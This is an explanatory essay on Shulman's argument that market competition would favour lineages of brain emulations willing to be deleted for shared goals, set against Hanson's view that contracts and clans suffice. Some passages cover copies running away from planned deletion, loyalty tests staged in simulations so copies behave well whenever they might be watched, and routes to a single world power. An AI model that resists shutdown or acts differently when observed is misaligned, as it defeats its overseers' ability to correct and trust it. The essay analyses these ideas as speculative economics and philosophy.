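# Selection for lineages of copies that sacrifice themselves for shared goals

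## What is the claim, and what must be understood first?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology in which software reproduces the working of one particular human brain closely enough to act as that person would. Nobody has built such a program (an "emulation"). If somebody did, it would be a file that its holder could copy at almost no cost, so copies of one gifted accountant could staff a whole tax office within a day. The copies would start with the same memories, skills and loyalties, but they would then lead separate lives, and each might come to want things for itself that the others could not also have.

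Carl Shulman, a visiting fellow at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. He expected such groups to make up most of the emulation population in an unregulated market. His January 2010 seminar in Oxford, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, applied the same reasoning to intelligent software in general.

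In its simplest form, the claim is that if lineages of copies compete, those whose members are willing to accept deletion for a shared goal will come to outnumber the rest. This is roughly because deleting one copy frees a computer for another, and a lineage whose members do not resist deletion can always give the computer to whichever copy will use it best.

### One person copied into two

A copy is one running individual made from a saved state of a mind. The fork is the moment after which two copies of the same state have separate experiences. A lineage is all the copies descended from one source state, including modified ones.

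Suppose an engineer, A, runs as an emulation and is designing a flood barrier for a town. At noon a technician saves A's state and starts it twice, as B and C, which replace A on the same computer. The design is due on Friday. The computer can run both copies at half speed, in which case neither will finish in time, or one at full speed. If one accepts deletion now, the other will finish and the town will get its barrier. The numbers below are invented, and only their order matters.

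| Outcome | A, before the fork | B, if B wants "that I survive and finish" | C, if C wants "that I survive and finish" | B and C, if both want the barrier built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B finishes, C is gone | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| C finishes, B is gone | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Both run on, no barrier | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Before the fork, A does not mind which of the two continues, since both will remember being A and A has no reason to favour either. Some philosophers consider this attitude rational. *Never forget where you came from*, Moore and Gottlieb's lecture notes on the British philosopher Derek Parfit, sets out his view that a person has as much reason for special concern about a future copy as about her own future self, even if the copy is, strictly speaking, somebody else. So A compares 10 with 4 in the first column and approves of the plan.

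A minute after the fork, the plan may be in trouble, though neither B nor C has changed its mind about anything. Each still wants what A wanted, "that I survive and finish". But "I" now refers to B when B thinks it and to C when C thinks it, and only one of the two wishes can come true. A preference that refers to its holder in this way is called an indexical preference. Although perfect copying makes B and C agree on every general question, such as which concrete is best for a flood barrier, they still want incompatible things.

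A fair coin toss gives each copy an average of 5, compared with 4 for continuing to run, so even two indexical copies would agree to it. But once the coin has landed, the loser gets 0 by keeping the agreement and 4 by continuing to run, so it would prefer to abandon the agreement.

If B and C both want the barrier built, the conflict is gone. They have a shared goal, which is a goal that picks out the same state of the world whichever copy holds it. B and C agree on the score of every outcome, and C can accept deletion without losing anything it cares about more.

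A shared goal need not be noble, or even impartial. If B and C both want B to survive, C's wish is odd, but the two do not disagree. A commenter under Wei Dai's forum post *Where do selfish values come from?* notes that caring about one particular individual can be a fixed goal about the world, which someone other than that individual could hold. The wish "that some copy of A goes on" is also a shared goal, and a copy might hold it because it regards the other copies as itself. Shulman defines a superorganism by what its members are willing to do and leaves their motive open, because many mixtures of values and beliefs about personal identity could produce that willingness.

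He also describes how the indexical preference could give rise to the shared one without any initial altruism. Suppose that A cares only about its own future selves, which he calls "copy-descendants", and not about "copy-siblings" made from a common ancestor. A still loses if B and C fight over the computer, since it cares equally about both. A therefore has a selfish reason to alter them beforehand, if anyone knows how, so that each cares about the other as much as about itself. This reason holds only until the fork. Afterwards, B would gain if C were altered this way, but has no such motive to be altered itself.

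### What selection needs

None of this yet shows that willing copies would become common. That part of the argument rests on natural selection, for which the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) gave three conditions in *The Units of Selection*. Individuals differ, the differences affect their rates of survival and reproduction, and offspring resemble their parents in this respect. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, describes this as perhaps the most commonly cited summary and offers more careful wordings, but the short version is enough for copies. Selection among them requires copying, heritable variation and differences in growth.

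The three conditions don't require genes or living bodies. Lewontin applied them to molecules, cells, populations and species, and they apply equally well to saved minds. Suppose one lineage doubles every ten days because its members step aside whenever another copy could use the hardware better, while a second lineage, whose members refuse, doubles every twenty. If each starts with one copy, after a hundred days there are 1,024 willing copies and 32 unwilling ones, even though the unwilling lineage has grown the whole time. Lewontin makes the same point about two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can eat. Selection occurs as long as their division times differ, even without a shortage. A shortage does determine what happens to the slower lineage. In Shulman's market, the faster lineage bids up the price of computers until the others can no longer afford to run.

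Whether one lineage grows faster than another depends on their surroundings. Lewontin describes an experiment in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put RNA molecules in a test tube with the enzyme that copies them and an inhibitor that slows the copying. The original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage. Similarly, readiness to be deleted speeds a lineage's growth only where somebody gains by deleting and replacing copies.

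Exact copying makes inheritance almost perfect, and for the same reason supplies no variation. If every emulation came from one person and never changed, selection would have no differences to act on. Those differences have to come from the choice of people to copy, from deliberate modification, or from what copies learn after they are made.

C leaves no copies once deleted, but its readiness to be deleted can still spread through B, and through the saved state both came from, if they carry the same readiness. Biologists measure such sharing by relatedness, which is roughly how much more likely the recipient of help is than a random competitor to carry the helper's gene or trait. For an exact copy in a varied population it is 1, the highest value for such a relative. W. D. Hamilton's rule weighs the helper's loss against the gain to its relatives. In a passage reproduced in *The social organism*,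 a post on a philosophy blog, he predicted that clones would show the highest degree of mutual altruism and no competition except what served the whole, and he thought the cells of many-celled bodies fit this prediction.

B and C may still fight over the computer even though their relatedness is 1. This is consistent with Hamilton's prediction, which is about the dispositions that selection would build up over many generations among clones. B and C have the dispositions of a human engineer whose ancestors, identical twins aside, never met a copy of themselves. We can therefore use the biology to predict which way selection would push, but it is much less useful for predicting the dispositions the first copies would start with.

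Selection can also favour a trait at one level and oppose it at another. Suppose a lineage has a thousand members willing to be deleted, and one of them changes after its fork so that it hides when its turn comes and makes copies of itself in the meantime. Its descendants become a larger share of the lineage every week, but the lineage does worse against its rivals. Lewontin describes the same pattern in the mould *Aspergillus*, where a mutant particle multiplies inside cells at the expense of the normal one, but cells that end up with only the mutant die. Selection among particles favours the mutant, while selection among cells opposes it. Similarly, the fast-dividing cells of a tumour crowd out the rest of the body that feeds them.

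Shulman's claim is about selection between lineages. It can come true only if selection within each lineage is weak or restrained. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, says the same of the evolution of multicellular bodies and insect colonies, where conflict inside the group had to be held in check. Selection between groups and selection within them are easy to confuse. Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala (2012), in *Superorganism*, an entry in the Alignment Forum's wiki, write that if some uploaded minds in a group were modified to sacrifice themselves for the group's benefit, they "would quickly dominate the group". This is doubtful as stated, because if the whole group benefits and only the modified members make the sacrifice, their share of the group shrinks even while the group does well. They would increase their share only if the benefit went mainly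 to modified members.

The three conditions do not determine how strong selection between lineages would be. Lewontin himself complained in 1970 that there were plenty of theories of selection above and below the individual but almost no direct evidence for them. Evidence has accumulated since, but his warning about generality still applies. The fact that lineages of copies could evolve by selection does not mean they would do so quickly.

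### What counts as one agent

If the argument is right, an observer might be able to treat a large population of copies as a single actor. Biologists have faced the same question about groups of cells and insects. In *Beyond society* (2009), David Queller and Joan Strassmann proposed that the defining trait of an organism is near-unanimous cooperation among its parts, with almost no conflict. Some honeybee colonies meet this definition, and so do a few pairs of mates. Their *Problems of multi-species organisms* (2016) uses a similar definition and adds that interaction alone is not enough. The malaria parasite and its host affect each other constantly, but each is adapted to thwart the other.

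The definition has two halves because cooperation and conflict vary separately. Strassmann stressed this in a Rice University press release, *What is the meaning of 'one'?* (2009), saying that the opposite of high cooperation is no cooperation, and that conflict belongs on another axis. Combining high or low cooperation with high or low conflict gives four kinds of group. The column on copies below extends the biologists' scheme.

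| | Low conflict | High conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **High cooperation** | Organism: a honeybee colony. Copies that divide the work and accept deletion when it helps | Society: a human city. Copies that work together and quarrel over who is to go |
| **Low cooperation** | Simple group: an ordinary aphid clone. Copies that work for separate firms and ignore one another | Competitors: a lion and a gazelle. Copies that bid against one another for the same computer |

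Here, a population of copies counts as a unified agent if it belongs in the top left-hand corner, so that its conduct can be predicted from one set of goals. Its members need not be in one place, since Queller and Strassmann allow that an organism's parts may be scattered or may interact only for a time. They need not share an origin either, since *Beyond society* lists clonality and high relatedness among the traits that an organism can do without. This is useful here because a definition based on common descent would make copies one agent automatically, when the question is whether they behave like one.

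This definition is still one choice among many. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Individuals*, two historians who reviewed two centuries of literature found twenty-three criteria for a biological individual. *Contextual organismality* describes a rival criterion, which counts a group as an organism when selection between groups has eliminated selection within them. That test would be hard to apply to copies because the first ones would have no history of selection, whereas cooperation and conflict can be observed in a week.

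This criterion makes it easier to distinguish three things that the word "copies" tends to blur: having the same origin, having the same goals, and acting together.

A shared origin does not guarantee cooperation. Members of an ordinary aphid clone are genetically identical and have no conflict with one another, but Queller and Strassmann point out in their lecture slides, *What is an organism?*, that they also do little for one another. Social aphids are also clones, but they cooperate, and Queller and Strassmann class them as organisms. They treat genetic similarity as a possible explanation of cooperation and keep it separate from the cooperation actually observed. Unrelated partners can also count as an organism, and the slides include anglerfish mates as an example.

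Copies that share goals may still fail to act together. If B and C both want the barrier built but cannot communicate, each works out that one of them should delete itself. Each willingly does so, and on Friday the town has no barrier. Copies that reason alike are rather prone to this mistake, because any argument that persuades one will persuade the other. They need a message, a rule or some difference between them that settles who goes. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, his reply to Shulman, grants that creatures with shared values can coordinate better, but holds that even perfectly matched values are compatible with quite poor coordination.

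Acting together does not require shared goals. B and C might cooperate for pay, each concerned with its own survival, and work well until the pay stops. An observer who watched them only while the pay lasted would take them for a unified agent. *Contextual organismality* warns against treating a group's place on the chart as fixed, since circumstances can strengthen or dissolve its unity. To learn whether B and C share goals, an observer would need to see what they do when one of them must be sacrificed.

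## Why would competition favour emulations that sacrifice themselves for their copies?

B and C had to settle only once which of them would go. In the market Shulman describes, copies would face that choice many times a day, because most of the gains he expects from copying depend on deleting somebody afterwards. He argues that emulations willing to be deleted would have an advantage in capturing those gains, and that competition would turn even a small advantage into a large majority. He bases this on a general rule, which he also applies to many-celled bodies and insect colonies, that selection for cooperation is stronger when the benefits of cooperating are larger.

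### What a lineage gains by deleting copies

People don't work equally well all day, because they get tired, bored and distracted, and they have to sleep. The operator of an emulation could save its state at regular intervals, find the state in which it worked best, and start a copy from that state whenever a short job came in. Once the copy finished, the operator would delete it and run another fresh copy on the same computer.

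Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tax accountant works eight hours a day at an average of 60% of her best pace. An emulation of her that kept the same schedule would do a third of 60%, or 20%, of the work it could do if it were always at its best. Restarting it every hour from its best state would yield five times as much work from the same computer, but would mean deleting 24 copies a day. Shulman suggests that the gain might be severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. For longer jobs, the operator could have one copy read the client's papers, save its state, and start each shorter piece of work from that saved state. Shulman's evidence that human output varies includes studies of long medical shifts and of rest breaks in computer work, but how much valuable work could be divided into such short pieces is a guess.

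Working from a peak state raises output once, but Shulman expects more from experiments in training because their results accumulate. An operator could teach thousands or millions of copies of one emulation in different ways, test them all, use the best performer as the template for the next round and delete the rest. The operator could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Most alterations would probably leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, but a few might help. Deletion makes the search affordable. Ten rounds of a thousand copies, with one winner each, would produce 9,990 rejected copies, and if they all refused deletion, the operator would have to keep 9,990 computers running.

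Whether this favours one lineage over another depends on whether the teaching methods discovered in the experiments work on everybody or only on copies of one person. Rival lineages can adopt a method that works on everybody, so Shulman thinks that the more idiosyncratic the methods are, the greater a superorganism's cumulative advantage. Nobody knows which kind of method would be more common.

Operators could test loyalty in much the same way. An employer can hardly test the same clerk twice with a staged bribe, but a copy restarted from a saved state would not remember the last test. Shulman imagines exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of the emulation's software. The tested copies' behaviour would be good evidence of how later copies from the same state would behave, at least in similar situations.

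Inspecting the software is the more speculative part of this. Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994), which anticipated much of Shulman's argument, compared an emulation (an "upload") to a program that somebody moves to a new kind of computer without understanding how it works. An engineer who can run a brain without understanding it may well be unable to identify its loyalties by inspecting the software.

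Test results also go out of date, because the copies go on having experiences. Hanson expected members of a family of a million copies to try harder to be different, including in their values. Shulman's remedy is to reset the copies, replacing running ones with fresh ones from a saved state. Members of a superorganism would agree to be deleted after a short period of work, before experience had changed their goals much. An office that reset its staff every evening would never contain a copy more than a day of experience beyond the state its employer had tested, even after fifty years. (Bodies that begin each generation as a single cell get a comparable fresh start.) Shulman thinks any number of copies with such stable, identical motives could cooperate even where no court would enforce a bargain between them.

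A reset, however, erases whatever the copy has learnt, so an accountant who goes back to the same saved state every evening never gets to know her clients. If the operator saves the experienced copy as the new template instead, the template keeps any change in the copy's values along with its skills, and the operator has to repeat the testing. Shulman proposes both fresh snapshots and resets but does not compare them. The period between resets must also be shorter than the time in which a copy might become unwilling to be deleted.

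The remaining gain comes from refraining from copying. Suppose a lineage has spent a fortune training an excellent accountant. The market pays each copy $100 a day, less one dollar for every thousand copies at work, and hardware costs $10 a day per copy. If all the copies multiply freely, their number will rise to 90,000, at which point the wage will only cover the hardware and nothing will be left to pay for the training. If the lineage stops at 45,000, the wage is $55 and the lineage earns about $2 million a day after hardware costs. But a member that secretly made one more copy and kept its surplus would gain nearly $45 a day, while the others would bear almost all of the resulting loss in wages.

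Software companies rely on patents, copyright and courts to stop unauthorised copying. Shulman expects these to work badly for emulations, partly because labour would make up a far larger share of business costs than any program does today, making piracy more rewarding. A lineage with stable shared goals could voluntarily refrain from excess copying and spend the profit on more experiments. Hanson had suggested in 1994 that some families of copies would centralise the decision about how many to make, to control prices. But in *Shulman On Superorgs* he objected that contracts and property rights could secure most of the gains Shulman describes without shared goals.

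### Who would accept deletion?

Shulman defines a superorganism by what its members are willing to do, so they need not agree on much else. Some hold, with Parfit, that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, meaning that memories, intentions and character carry on in whatever body or computer. For such a person, being deleted and replaced by a copy made the night before might be no worse than forgetting a drunken evening. Hanson made the same comparison in 1994 and predicted that evolution would favour uploads who felt this way, because they would take gambles that others refused. If a new copy costs $1,000 to set up and has a one in five chance of earning $10,000, the lineage doubles its money on average, but four copies in five go broke and lose their computers.

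Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought that she dies. He grants that the question was only about a person's future successor, whereas B and C are siblings. The difference matters because deleting C an hour after the fork destroys an hour of experience that B does not share, and deleting C after ten years destroys ten years of it. So a copy that believes in psychological continuity might accept deletion after a short job or at an evening reset, but not after a career.

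Other people might regard deletion as death and accept it anyway. Shulman's example is a soldier who is willing to die for her country, and who might be willing to do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects and commitments. A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, might endorse switching off one emulation to run another that would do more good. These guesses about motives are reasonable but untested. Soldiers accept the risk of death for a country in danger, but the same devotion might not survive daily deletion for routine government work.

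People whose emulations would sacrifice themselves for their copies need not be common. Hanson expected investors to look for the few capable candidates with the most extreme and pliable values, because they would be the most likely to repay a loan. He thought copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every job. Shulman expects the best candidates to combine high productivity with suitable values and views about personal identity.

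It is easy to recruit the wrong people, though, because a person's consent to being copied is poor evidence that the copies will accept deletion. A commenter in *Superintelligence 18*, the notes of an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, argues that some people would agree to copying with hardly any assurance about what would happen to the copy, most obviously egoists who do not identify with their copies. Such an egoist consents because he doesn't care what happens to the copy, but the copy is an egoist too and will object to its own deletion.

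If the available people were not willing enough to sacrifice themselves, training might make them so. An operator who can search thousands of copies for a better accountant can also search them for one that minds deletion less, and an original like A has its own reason to want this done before the fork. He also leaves open the empirical question of how far anyone could push a human mind this way without making it unfit for work.

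### From a small advantage to a majority

Shulman expects competition among emulations to be unusually harsh, so he thinks lineages willing to sacrifice themselves for their copies would take over if their willingness made them more productive. Higher productivity doesn't always lead to a takeover, since plenty of productive firms share a market with less productive ones.

Hanson worked out most of the economics in 1994, using the example of a contract lawyer who agrees to be copied if the copy's wages would cover its living costs and repay the loan for its hardware. She keeps making copies as long as the wage is above her minimum, and each copy lowers the wage. A few people who reason this way are enough to bring the wages of all contract lawyers down to the lowest that any of them will accept, and a large fraction of the profession may then be copies of one woman. Shulman adds that the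 growing population would bid up the price of computing until it equalled the falling wage. With perfect competition, an emulation would earn just enough to pay for the computer it runs on.

When emulations earn only enough to cover their running costs, a small productivity advantage is enough to displace those that won't sacrifice themselves. For example, an emulation might earn $10 a day and pay all of it for its computer. A new lineage whose members accept deletion gets 5% more work out of the same computer, worth $10.50 a day. It can offer $10.25 in rent, and as it expands, the rent rises above $10. The self-concerned emulation works as well as before, but it can no longer pay the rent.

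Shulman's argument applies only to self-concerned emulations that depend on wages. One that owned land, shares or its own computer could go on living. He also predicts only that superorganisms would be the majority.

Differences in growth have the same effect more slowly, even if nobody is priced out. Suppose two lineages start at the same size, and one grows 10% in each cycle while the other grows 5%. After 50 cycles the first is larger by a factor of (1.10 ÷ 1.05)^50, or about 10 to 1. This lead depends only on the ratio between the two growth factors, so it would be the same if computers were so scarce that the first lineage stayed the same size while the second shrank by 4.5% a cycle.

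| Cycles | Lead of the faster lineage, from an equal start | Its share of the two, from an equal start | Its share, if it starts as one copy in a thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 to 1 | 91% | 1% |
| 100 | 105 to 1 | 99% | 9% |
| 150 | 1,070 to 1 | 99.9% | 52% |
| 200 | 11,000 to 1 | 99.99% | 92% |

A rare lineage therefore looks unimportant for a long time. How long depends on the length of a cycle, for which Shulman relies on Hanson's estimate that an economy of emulations might double in size every few weeks or faster. If the quicker lineage doubled every three weeks, 50 cycles would take less than five months, compared with 1,250 years if each cycle were a human generation of 25 years.

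The arithmetic is certain, but it uses invented growth rates and assumes that the gap between them lasts. If rivals learned the better lineage's methods after ten cycles, its lead would stop growing at about 1.6 to 1. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether successful training methods work on only one brain or on all of them. Shulman writes only that the productivity gains "could easily" produce such dominance.

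Hanson expected selection in the long run to favour whatever values brought a lineage the highest return on its investments. He thought that uploads who copied themselves wildly, because they liked having many copies, would be more numerous for a while and then lose out, as would those who were reluctant to copy themselves. This supports Shulman's claim that restraint in copying can be an advantage.

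Hanson also assumed that uploads would arrive before human-level artificial intelligence. He expected many of his predictions to stop holding once such intelligence was available at a competitive price, or once engineers could merge copies or split off parts of a mind. The broader version of the argument in Shulman's Oxford seminar does not depend on uploads arriving first.

### Why national laws might not stop it

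A government could forbid the deletion of emulations or limit their numbers. In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007), the bioethicist James Hughes said he would favour strong regulation to slow such a transition down. Hanson replied that the only way to keep upload wages far above the cost of making an upload was to prevent the vast majority of uploads from ever existing. A government would also have to severely limit how many copies each upload could make if it wanted to escape Darwinian selection. He said this would take population controls far harsher than China's, and that he was describing the problem without advocating a solution.

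Shulman accepts that a state could in principle regulate, though he suspects it would need emulated police officers, who might themselves have to form a superorganism to keep their values stable. His main objection is that competition between states would undermine regulation. Suppose one country permits self-sacrificing emulations and doubles its economy every three weeks, while another forbids them and takes four. If they start out equal, the permissive country's economy is twenty times larger after a year. Shulman expects countries that forbid such emulations either to drop their rules to keep up or to fall under the faster country's influence, possibly by force. Hanson similarly argued in 1994 that without a world government or strong international agreements, a ban on uploads would only delay them until some country went ahead.

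This part of the argument is a political forecast that depends on a large, lasting difference in growth and on governments failing to agree.

Shulman also thinks that superorganisms would have an advantage in war beyond their wealth. He imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction, one populated by superorganisms and the other by self-concerned individuals. Whichever strikes first destroys the other completely, but retaliation kills 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. Self-concerned inhabitants would each face a 90% chance of death, so they have strong reason not to attack. Superorganisms could use the spoils of war to build new hardware and replace the lost copies, so for them the loss would be like the deletion and replacement that happens every working day. Growing from 10% of the population back to 100% takes a little over three doublings, or about ten weeks if the population doubles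 every three weeks. The threat of retaliation might therefore deter the self-concerned power but not the superorganisms.

The contrast with self-concerned emulations is less sharp than it looks, because they could have saved states too. If they regarded a restart from last night's state as survival, and could rely on somebody to restart them, the 90% might not frighten them either. Hanson observed in 1994 that uploaded soldiers with recent backups need not fear death, but he saw this as little more than a source of cheaper military labour, and thought it gave almost no indication of whether attack or defence would have the advantage. Shulman's example also depends on the attacker's saved states surviving the retaliation, and on the strike leaving spoils to take even though it completely destroys the enemy.

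### One world power, or competition without limit

Shulman concludes that superorganisms would tend to predominate unless some form of global governance restrained the evolutionary pressures. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such an arrangement a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. Shulman thinks superorganisms would make a singleton easier to build.

A ruler with one trusted saved state could start billions of copies of it to staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force, and could replace each copy after a short period of duty so that its loyalties did not change. There might be as many of these officials as other residents. Shulman notes that this force could ban weapons of mass destruction or uphold a liberal constitution, but could equally maintain a permanent totalitarian state. But every copy would share any flaw that tests of the saved state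 had missed.

Rival lineages could use resets to enforce treaties. Shulman describes two states that distrust each other but both want to restrict a dangerous technology. Each is governed by copies from its own lineage, and they send out inspection teams with members from both. The inspectors run inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering, and they all see the same sensory feeds. Their messages home are short and public, which leaves little room for codes, and each member has its own means of warning the world of a violation. Regular resets erase the inspectors' memories of everything else they have seen, so a state can open its military sites to them without revealing its secrets. By extending such agreements to more and more lineages, the parties could end up with a single world power.

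They would have a strong motive to do so, because the alternative is competition in which any lineage that falls behind can no longer afford to run. Some changes to an emulation's software might raise productivity but risk insanity or altered values, and lineages that refused the risk would lose to those that took it. Bostrom warned in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that such competition could eliminate happiness, humour and even conscious experience. Shulman adds Hanson's 1998 suggestion that competing space colonists might come to spend almost everything they had on colonising faster, leaving little for lives worth living.

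On Shulman's account, superorganisms therefore make endless competition less likely, but a single power with objectionable values more likely. Selection would already be at work before any such power existed, so by the time the lineages joined forces, their values might be quite inhuman. He advises selecting, testing and cultivating the first emulations for benevolence, so that the lineages that later form a world government would have diverged less from human values.

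## Could contracts and property do the same work without shared goals?

Robin Hanson mostly agrees with the economics in Shulman's argument, much of which was his own, but he doubts that the copies have to share goals. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he notes that farmers who could not grow enough food faced starvation, and that more efficient farmers often drove out the rest, without either side having to be devoted to the other. Hanson thinks that property, contracts and trade would move computers from less productive emulations to more productive ones in much the same way.

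Emulations would even have an advantage over farmers, because an emulation can agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy is made. The terms would be that the copy starts with certain resources and its life ends when it can no longer pay to live. In the flood barrier case, A could sign an agreement before the fork that the technician will toss a coin and stop the losing copy. A has no reason to refuse. The loser would still rather keep running, but the technician controls the computer. The town gets its barrier even if B and C each still want "that I survive and finish".

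Hanson grants that competition would favour people who accept such deals peacefully, but he thinks this would take much less selection than producing loyal devotion to a superorganism. A commenter in *Superintelligence 18* similarly argues that employers would only need people willing to make copies of themselves knowing the copies will earn low wages, not people eager to give up everything for their employers. If a large fraction of the population is willing, employers would hardly need to select at all.

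### Clans and spurs

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) forecasts a society of emulations in which all the copies of one original human form a clan. He expects the thousand most productive clans to earn most of the wages. Emulations trust their clans more than people today trust their families or identical twins, so clans borrow money, negotiate pay and bear legal liability as units. To protect this unity, members avoid arguing or competing with one another. Clan loyalty also causes problems, and the society needs strict policies against nepotism. Clans do not replace firms, which employ members of many clans and mix different ways of thinking in their teams.

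"Spurs", copies that start at the beginning of a working day and end or retire by its close, do most of the work. Many of their tasks take about an hour. Hanson estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, although the clan loses whatever they would have learnt from the work. Shulman expected a similar, severalfold gain from restarting copies at their peak. But Hanson's emulations think of a spur's end as choosing not to remember a part of themselves, rather than as death.

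A spur therefore needs much less devotion than a member of a superorganism does. It loses a few hours of memory when it ends, and even a selfish spur can accept that if it counts the original as itself. It doesn't need to believe in the work either. An accountant's spur can think tax returns are pointless and still stop at six, because the original accountant benefits. In Shulman's war, by contrast, nine in ten members accept destruction for the group, whatever they have lived through since the fork.

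A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, asked why selection should favour emulations who deny that a spur's ending is death, when it might equally favour emulations who are willing to die, as honeybees and ants are. For an hour's job, both attitudes lead to the same behaviour, so neither gives a lineage an advantage. The behaviour would differ only after longer jobs, when a spur unwilling to die has more to lose.

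A contract could get round this by promising every spur retirement at a slow speed, which would leave few with much reason to fight. Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed, so one that costs $10 a day at full speed would cost one cent a day at a thousandth of that speed. But an office that makes 24 spurs a day and retires them all at a thousandth of normal speed will, after six weeks, spend as much on its retirees as on the computer that does the work. Slowing them further would cut the bill, but at a millionth of normal speed, one second of experience takes more than eleven days. Hanson expects most emulations to be temporary copies, deleted after a short task.

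### Where enforcement runs out

A contract usually works by threatening whoever breaks it with a loss. That threat does little to deter a spur that is due to end at six and runs away at five, because it has nothing left to lose. A court could fine its clan instead, since Hanson's clans bear liability together, but that deters only a spur that cares what happens to its clan. With any other spur, the operator has to rely on security to keep it from escaping. So Hanson's scheme needs either very good security or a modest amount of the concern for relatives that it was meant to do without.

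The law might also protect a copy that runs away. Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, thought that superorganisms would have a particularly strong advantage where the law forbids deleting an emulation against its will. A firm whose emulations refused deletion would have to pay for obsolete workers indefinitely, even when demand fell. Where the law permits involuntary deletion, he expected the advantage to be smaller, though perhaps still real. An agreement made before copying doesn't fit neatly into either case, because the original consented and the copy remembers consenting, but the copy now refuses. Whether Hanson's contracts can replace willingness depends heavily on whether a court would enforce that earlier consent against the copy.

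The discussion in *Superintelligence 18* ran into the same difficulty. One commenter proposed treating a lineage as a single legal person, with one vote, joint responsibility for crimes and control over its internal affairs. Another objected that copies range from exact duplicates to something more like children, so the law would need to distinguish members the lineage may delete from members that may leave. If the law allowed deletion but forbade abuse, it would also have to decide whether threatening deletion was abuse. The first commenter suggested a yearly quota of "emancipations", tied to economic growth, for copies that had changed enough. That would stop lineages from splitting without limit, but the copies still waiting would have the same reason to run away.

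Hanson is less worried about theft. In *Shulman On Superorgs* he accepts that copies with shared values might steal less from one another, but says they would still need protection against copies of other people, who might even enslave them. Once a society has property rights for that purpose, he thinks applying them within a lineage would cost little extra. He also argues in *The Age of Em* that low wages would remove most of the profit from owning slaves. That holds for an emulation that earns only the rent of its computer, but a stolen copy of the accountant, whose lineage limits her numbers to keep her wage up, would earn the thief nearly $45 a day. Members of the lineage might also make extra copies in secret. A contract can forbid this, but enforcing it still requires someone to find the hidden computer.

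Hanson describes ingenious ways of dealing with secrecy, several of which use spurs. Police spurs could study private information and report only violations of the law. Two negotiators could put spurs in a sealed "safe", where one spur shows the other its secrets and only a yes or no comes out. Emulations would also agree to spend time in simulations they could not distinguish from reality, so one that suspects a tempting situation is a test has a reason to behave well. These methods make distrust easier to manage, and superorganisms could use them too. But they depend on the spurs ending as planned, and a police spur that had just read a rival firm's secrets would be valuable if it ran away.

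Contracts are harder to rely on in war, because no court has authority over both sides. Shared goals within each lineage do not make two lineages trust each other either, which is why Shulman's proposal relied on joint inspection teams. But shared goals would matter within each side. Bostrom thought a superorganism might excel at coercion because its soldiers and officials would be uniformly loyal. Hanson agrees that the gains from coordination in war can be huge, but he finds it far less obvious how much shared values contribute to it. Human armies achieve a good deal of coordination through pay, training and punishment.

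### What shared goals save

Even where contracts work, people have to negotiate them and check that the parties keep them. Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, applied this point to artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that could do the full range of human intellectual work. Larger firms can spread fixed costs over more output, but the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number, which limits how large companies grow. According to the post, a company staffed by AGIs that all served its chief executive's intentions could grow much larger because it would avoid almost all the coordination costs that come from differences in values. Wei Dai saw no reason, on efficiency grounds alone, why copies of one AGI should not run an entire economy.

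One of these costs arises when people with different interests cannot safely tell each other the truth. Suppose it costs a surveyor $10 to supply each map of a river bed. The map is worth $100 to one engineering office and $50 to another, but she does not know which is which. If she charges $100, she sells one map and makes $90. If she charges $50, she sells two and makes $80. So she charges $100, and the second office goes without a map worth $40 more to it than it costs to supply. Asking the offices doesn't help, because both would name a low figure. If the surveyor and the offices were copies with the same goals, she could ask them and supply both. Bostrom describes similar waste in bargaining, where two people who could share a dollar get nothing because each thinks she deserves sixty cents.

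Bostrom also regarded self-deletion as a special case of the benefits that an organisation gets from fanatically devoted members, who would also work long hours for little pay, avoid office politics and need less supervision. This matters for Hanson's reply because deletion is one of the easier things to write into a contract. Anybody with access to the computer can check whether a copy is still running, but it is much harder to check whether an accountant has been honest about a mistake or worked as hard as she could. Contracts may therefore secure the gains from deletion while organisations with shared goals keep much of their advantage.

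How much contracts and property could achieve without shared goals depends on why large organisations work badly. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment, commented on Wei Dai's post that in his experience of large companies, the trouble was that the company's plan was too large and complex for him to understand easily, not that he wanted something different from the company. He added that explaining the plan to everyone might take a lot of work even if all the workers had the same aims. Wei Dai replied with an arrangement he credited to Hanson, in which each division runs like a separate company and a chief executive looks for rare chances to gain by coordinating them. Shah came to think that conflicts of interest were the larger problem. Wei Dai remained somewhat unsure, because Hanson had written that many other factors influence coordination. He could not find where Hanson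 had listed them, and Hanson had not answered when he asked.

### The size at which sharing goals stops paying

Hanson was more specific about what it would take to keep goals the same. He suspects Shulman of imagining a mind's values as a small file, so that storing the same file in every part of a large system would take no more resources than storing different ones. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he doubts that values separate neatly from the rest of a mind. When parts of a system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change along with their skills, and finding and removing the differences may take a lot of work. He also argues that, because genetic and cultural evolution have long adapted human minds to loyal teams, an operator who made them more loyal might lose something else, such as mental agility.

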